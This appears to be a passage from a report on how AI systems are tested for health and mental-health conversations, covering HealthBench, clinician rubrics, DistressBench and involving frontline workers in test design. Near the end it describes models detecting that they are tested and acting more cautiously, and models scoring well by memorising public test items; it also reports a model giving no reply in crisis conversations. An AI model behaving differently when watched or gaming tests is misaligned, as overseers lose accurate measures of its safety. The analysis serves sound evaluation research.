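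A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, which was between 55% and 75% of the time. In the paper's analysis of 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians, those who judged the same answer by the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

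Differences in how strict doctors were explained only 2.4% of the variation in these judgements. Most of the variation depended on the particular case. Doctors agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. They were also much more likely to disagree when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, though this explained only a small part of the disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty did not affect how often they disagreed.

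Test writers have reason to get the details of a case from someone who has dealt with one like it, because that person may know facts that a short description omits. A physician who reads "patient asks for more painkillers" has to guess at the rest, but a surgery administrator who knew about a weekend request could supply the deciding fact.

### What the newest scores mean

Scores on HealthBench rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, and 59.8% for o3, from 2025. But newer models have not always done better. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, picked out the 610 conversations that concerned mental health and tested 20 models on them. In three leading families, the newest model scored slightly lower than the one before it:

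| Newer model | Score | Previous model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.1% | Claude Opus 5 | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0% | GPT-5.5 | 62.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.8% | Kimi K2.6 | 62.7% |

The difference between the two GPT models is marginal, and the other two differences are small but clear. A company that replaces a model with its successor therefore can't assume the new one handles these conversations at least as well.

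Only 19 of the 610 HealthBench conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm. Even if a model handled all 19 perfectly, its true failure rate could be as high as about 16%, by the rule of three. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found similarly low rates in a large collection of health tests, where suicidal thoughts came up in 0.39% of queries and self-harm in 0.19%. Most of these queries came from forum posts. Only nine of the 73 about suicidal thoughts were in tests that used conversations, which is how people talk to chatbots.

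These percentages may well be higher than the share of such messages in real life, but nine or 19 cases are too few to measure a failure rate, whatever share of the test they make up.

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder test based on clinicians' own work. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians, while answers written by physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians had web access and unlimited time. About a third of the test came from attempts to make models fail, and the test contained 3.5 times the natural share of the hardest cases. Choosing cases this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it means that neither score is a success rate for an ordinary day's work.

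Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, gives a much higher figure, with "99% Clinical Safety Benchmarks" in the headline of an article on OpenAI's November health products. A hospital should ask which cases the 99% covers, since a system could get 99% on common cases and fail on every instance of a rare one.

### Clinicians and sensitive conversations

OpenAI has also used clinicians to test how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, who wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies and advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from an updated GPT-5 and earlier models.

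The first four rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The last row is the updated model's failure rate on the automated tests multiplied by the share of messages.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all ChatGPT messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Reduction in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
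| Automated tests passed, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated tests passed, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Estimated share of all messages with a bad reply | 0.0008% | 0.0045% | 0.0009% |

The last row adds up to roughly 62 bad replies per million messages. This is probably too high for the conversations OpenAI can detect, because OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to cause failures, but it leaves out any distress that the company's software does not recognise. The suicide column makes up most of the total mainly because messages about suicide are more common. The model's failure rate was only slightly higher for suicide than for psychosis (9% against 8%).

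OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so the same share would be over 1.5 million people.

The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. This is fair but not good agreement, since random guessing would produce 50%, and a model trained to satisfy one clinician would regularly give replies that another found undesirable. Some of the disagreement may come from missing context, as it did among the HealthBench physicians.

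OpenAI's order of work also limited what the clinicians could contribute. The company mapped the types of harm and began measuring them before it asked outside experts to review its definitions. Experts reviewing a list can point out items that are wrong, but they are less likely to bring up a danger missing from it. A better way to find missing dangers would be to ask each clinician, before showing them the list, which conversations had worried them most.

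OpenAI changed its approach to testing in 2026. In February, it announced tests that simulate long conversations (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). In May, it described a feature that makes short notes about earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can consider them in a later conversation. Clinicians advised on when to make a note and how long to use it. OpenAI reported that safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). It did not give the underlying rates, so it is unclear how many failures remained. In ordinary chats, it found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

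The notes give ChatGPT some of the context a receptionist has when they recognise a caller. A request that looks harmless on its own may be alarming to someone who remembers what the same person asked last week.

In September OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests focused on emergencies, so this one also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and people supporting someone else.

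In all of this work, a company is testing its own product. At a workshop in March 2026 organised by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, participants broadly agreed that it is not enough for AI companies to measure their systems against their own rubrics. They wanted shared tests and a standing advisory group that included clinicians and people with experience of mental illness, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026).

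In August, the AI research organisation Transluce followed with an independent test, simulating more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models from several companies. More than 30 clinical experts helped to define and check the 14 kinds of behaviour the test measured. Recent models almost never encouraged or assisted suicide, but some still helped with creative writing when details suggested that the user was writing about their own death. A few helped users write farewell notes. These are good examples of edge cases, because a request that looks like an ordinary writing task can be dangerous when it comes from someone at risk of suicide.

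### Asking people before designing the tests

Most of these projects began with a broad subject, such as health or suicide. An organisation that wants to automate a particular job can begin with the job instead. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a way of doing this. "Context specification" means finding out what matters to the people in a workplace and turning it into things that a test can measure. It has three main steps:

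1. Collect what people care about, using interviews, workshops, surveys and documents.
2. Group their concerns and give each a precise definition.
3. Work out how the AI system could affect each one, and what evidence would reveal it.

The result is a "Context Brief", which records who is involved, how the work runs, where people make decisions, what remains uncertain and what evidence the organisation needs. The people who write the tests can work from this brief, though it does not contain finished tests.

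Holmes and colleagues suggest using language models to summarise policies and logs and propose discussion topics, but they think that finding out about informal workarounds and time pressure usually requires talking to people. They also separate questions that a developer can answer on a computer from those that require watching people at work. For example, a developer can mostly test on a computer whether software ranks job applicants sensibly, but finding out whether busy staff accept its top choice without looking further requires watching them work.

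The table applies the idea to three situations like those in earlier sections. The workers' remarks and the tests are invented.

| What a worker might say | What to measure | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| "When they ask about food, it's often about something else." | Whether the system notices an indirect request for help | Users ask for diet tips and mention in passing that they have stopped eating with their family |
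| "If a parent says meningitis, find out why straight away." | Whether the system acts on a fear the caller names | Callers name the disease first, then give the symptoms in different orders |
| "Those two report each other every month." | Whether a family's history misleads the system | Two reports with the same allegation, one of them from a parent who has made six unfounded reports |

The third test needs to be paired with another in which the feuding parent's seventh report is true. Otherwise a system could pass by learning to ignore feuding parents. The reasons recorded in override logs, like those kept by the Allegheny supervisors, could supply cases of both kinds.

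There is not yet much evidence that context specification works. The only example in the paper is a hypothetical railway that uses AI to help choose staff for its control rooms. The process depends on decent documents and skilled interviewers, and office politics can limit what people will put on record.

The railway example also shows how easily frontline workers are left out. Its interviews are with human resources staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. The brief lists an operations representative and includes the possibility that the software's criteria do not match the skills needed to manage disruption. But nobody interviews a serving controller, who may know best what kind of person copes when a train breaks down in a tunnel at rush hour.

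### Who writes the tests

Few published tests draw on frontline workers who are not licensed professionals. HealthBench relied on physicians, and OpenAI's later work relied on physicians, psychologists and other licensed experts. There seems to be no well-known equivalent written by content moderators, emergency call handlers or care assistants.

Companies understandably prefer physicians, because a licence is easy to check and a test approved by doctors is easier to defend in court than one approved by receptionists. But receptionists also know about the patients who gave up on the phone before reaching a doctor.

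The closest thing to a test written by helpline staff is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which the data company Scale AI published in October 2026. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the paper tests 25 models on them. Each conversation has its own rubric, with criteria weighted from 1 to 20. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%.

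The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content but only 46% of those on calming the situation. In 35% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of those replies still directed the user to some human help, but in a sample of 200 conversations, 5.5% offered none.

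One of the models returned no reply in 7.5% of the conversations. It did so in about a third of those in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide. Older safety tests often counted a refusal as a success, and such a test would have counted every missing reply as a pass. Someone who has worked on a crisis line would be unlikely to treat silence as a success.

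Having a language model draft rubrics to save experts' time may introduce criteria the experts would not have chosen themselves. Rein and colleagues had a language model write a first draft from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then revised it heavily, rewording 88.5% of the draft criteria and adding 1,731 of their own. But the instructions for the draft had listed seven topics, including safety disclaimers, so every conversation ended up with a criterion about disclaimers. The median model met only 8% of these. It is unclear how many of the clinicians would have asked for a disclaimer if they had written the criteria from scratch.

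The clinicians also disagreed about what counted as recognising a crisis. Some apparently wanted the reply to name the user's distress, while others accepted other signs of recognition. Nobody had stated which standard to use. This small piece of tacit knowledge about the job came to light only because several people had to grade the same replies.

Other projects consult a wider range of people, usually in a lesser role. Practitioners from Singapore's frontline suicide-prevention and mental health services carried out a clinical review for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026). Transluce's experts included staff of Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service for people in crisis.

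The design of a test can change its result. *K-Bench* (2026), another test of mental health conversations, concludes that current models can do remarkably well in high-risk conversations when the danger emerges gradually. Rein and colleagues conclude that leading models do not yet meet the standard for crisis support. Both could be right, because the two tests use different conversations and scoring.

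Scale AI recruited paid contributors through an online platform to write DistressBench. An organisation closing a helpline could hire its own staff to do the same work before they left. Some might not have licences, but a clinician could check their rubrics. The staff would mainly supply the situations for the tests.

### Tests that go out of date

A test can become less useful even if nobody changes it, most simply when every model passes. This happened with multiple-choice medical exams, and was one reason for creating HealthBench. Such a test is still worth running to check that a new model hasn't got worse, but it can't show which of two good models is safer.

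Once a test is on the public web, its conversations and rubrics can also end up in training data, and a model may then score well by memorizing the answers. Rein and colleagues published half of DistressBench and kept the other half private, so a model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it. But outsiders can't check the private half for mistakes.

Another approach is to generate new conversations for every run. In Sword Health's *MindEval*, one language model plays the patient, the model under test plays the clinician, and a third scores the result. The company argues that this makes the test harder to cheat and easy to update. But the patients come from a fixed set of profiles, so the new conversations cover the same problems and won't include a danger that nobody wrote into a profile.

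Tests and their results can also go out of date. An answer that was correct last year becomes wrong when a crisis line gets a new number or teenagers adopt a new code word for self-harm. Results for an old version of a product no longer apply if the product changes, as Tessa did when its supplier added a new feature. Each test case should therefore have a date, a note of why the worker thought it mattered, and the name of someone who will check it again.

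A model may also detect that it is being tested. If it behaves more cautiously in tests than in real conversations, its score will be too high. Test cases are often recognisable. For example, the user may explain everything neatly in the first message, or mention every warning sign within three sentences. Real callers often ramble, contradict themselves and leave out the important part.

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude, and *K-Bench* compared its synthetic patients with real conversations between people and AI. Frontline workers could also help, since someone who has answered thousands of calls can probably tell which test callers sound wrong. But a conversation that convinces a call handler may still contain patterns a model can detect, so developers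 should also compare the test results with a sample of the system's real conversations on the same subjects. If the system does clearly worse in the real conversations, the test scores are too high.

### New cases after the staff have gone

Tests based on workers' past experience cover only dangers that somebody has already met. Suppose a helpline has 200 staff who each take 10,000 calls a year. If a new danger appears in one call in 50,000, they will meet it about 40 times a year. If software takes over 95% of the calls and ten staff remain, they will meet it only twice a year. If they recognise it half the time, they will take a year on average to first notice it. By then the software will have handled about 38 such calls.

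The ten staff should receive some calls chosen at random as well as those the software flags as difficult. The flagged calls will cover dangers the software can already detect, but it may classify a call about a new danger as routine, and staff who received only flagged calls would never hear it. They would meet few dangers in the random calls, but they would stay familiar with ordinary calls, and they need that familiarity to notice a strange one.

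Cases can come from outside the organisation too. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) invited experts and organisations to submit tests of how AI affects people. Contributors describe the kind of user, the information the model has about that user, and one or more messages that might lead the model to go wrong. They also describe information that is withheld from the model but shapes how the simulated user behaves, which is a good place to record frontline knowledge. For example, a bank worker could specify that somebody in the room is telling the caller what to say, and that the caller will not mention this unless the system asks whether he is alone.

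But an open call depends on people having something to submit. If every bank automated its phone lines at once, each could still use the others' old cases, but none would have many staff left to notice a new kind of fraud. They would learn about it mainly from customers' complaints, and only after the money had gone. Banks could shorten the delay by sharing complaints and turning each confirmed fraud into a test within days. They would still need someone who knew the work to listen to the recording and identify when a good call handler would have become suspicious.
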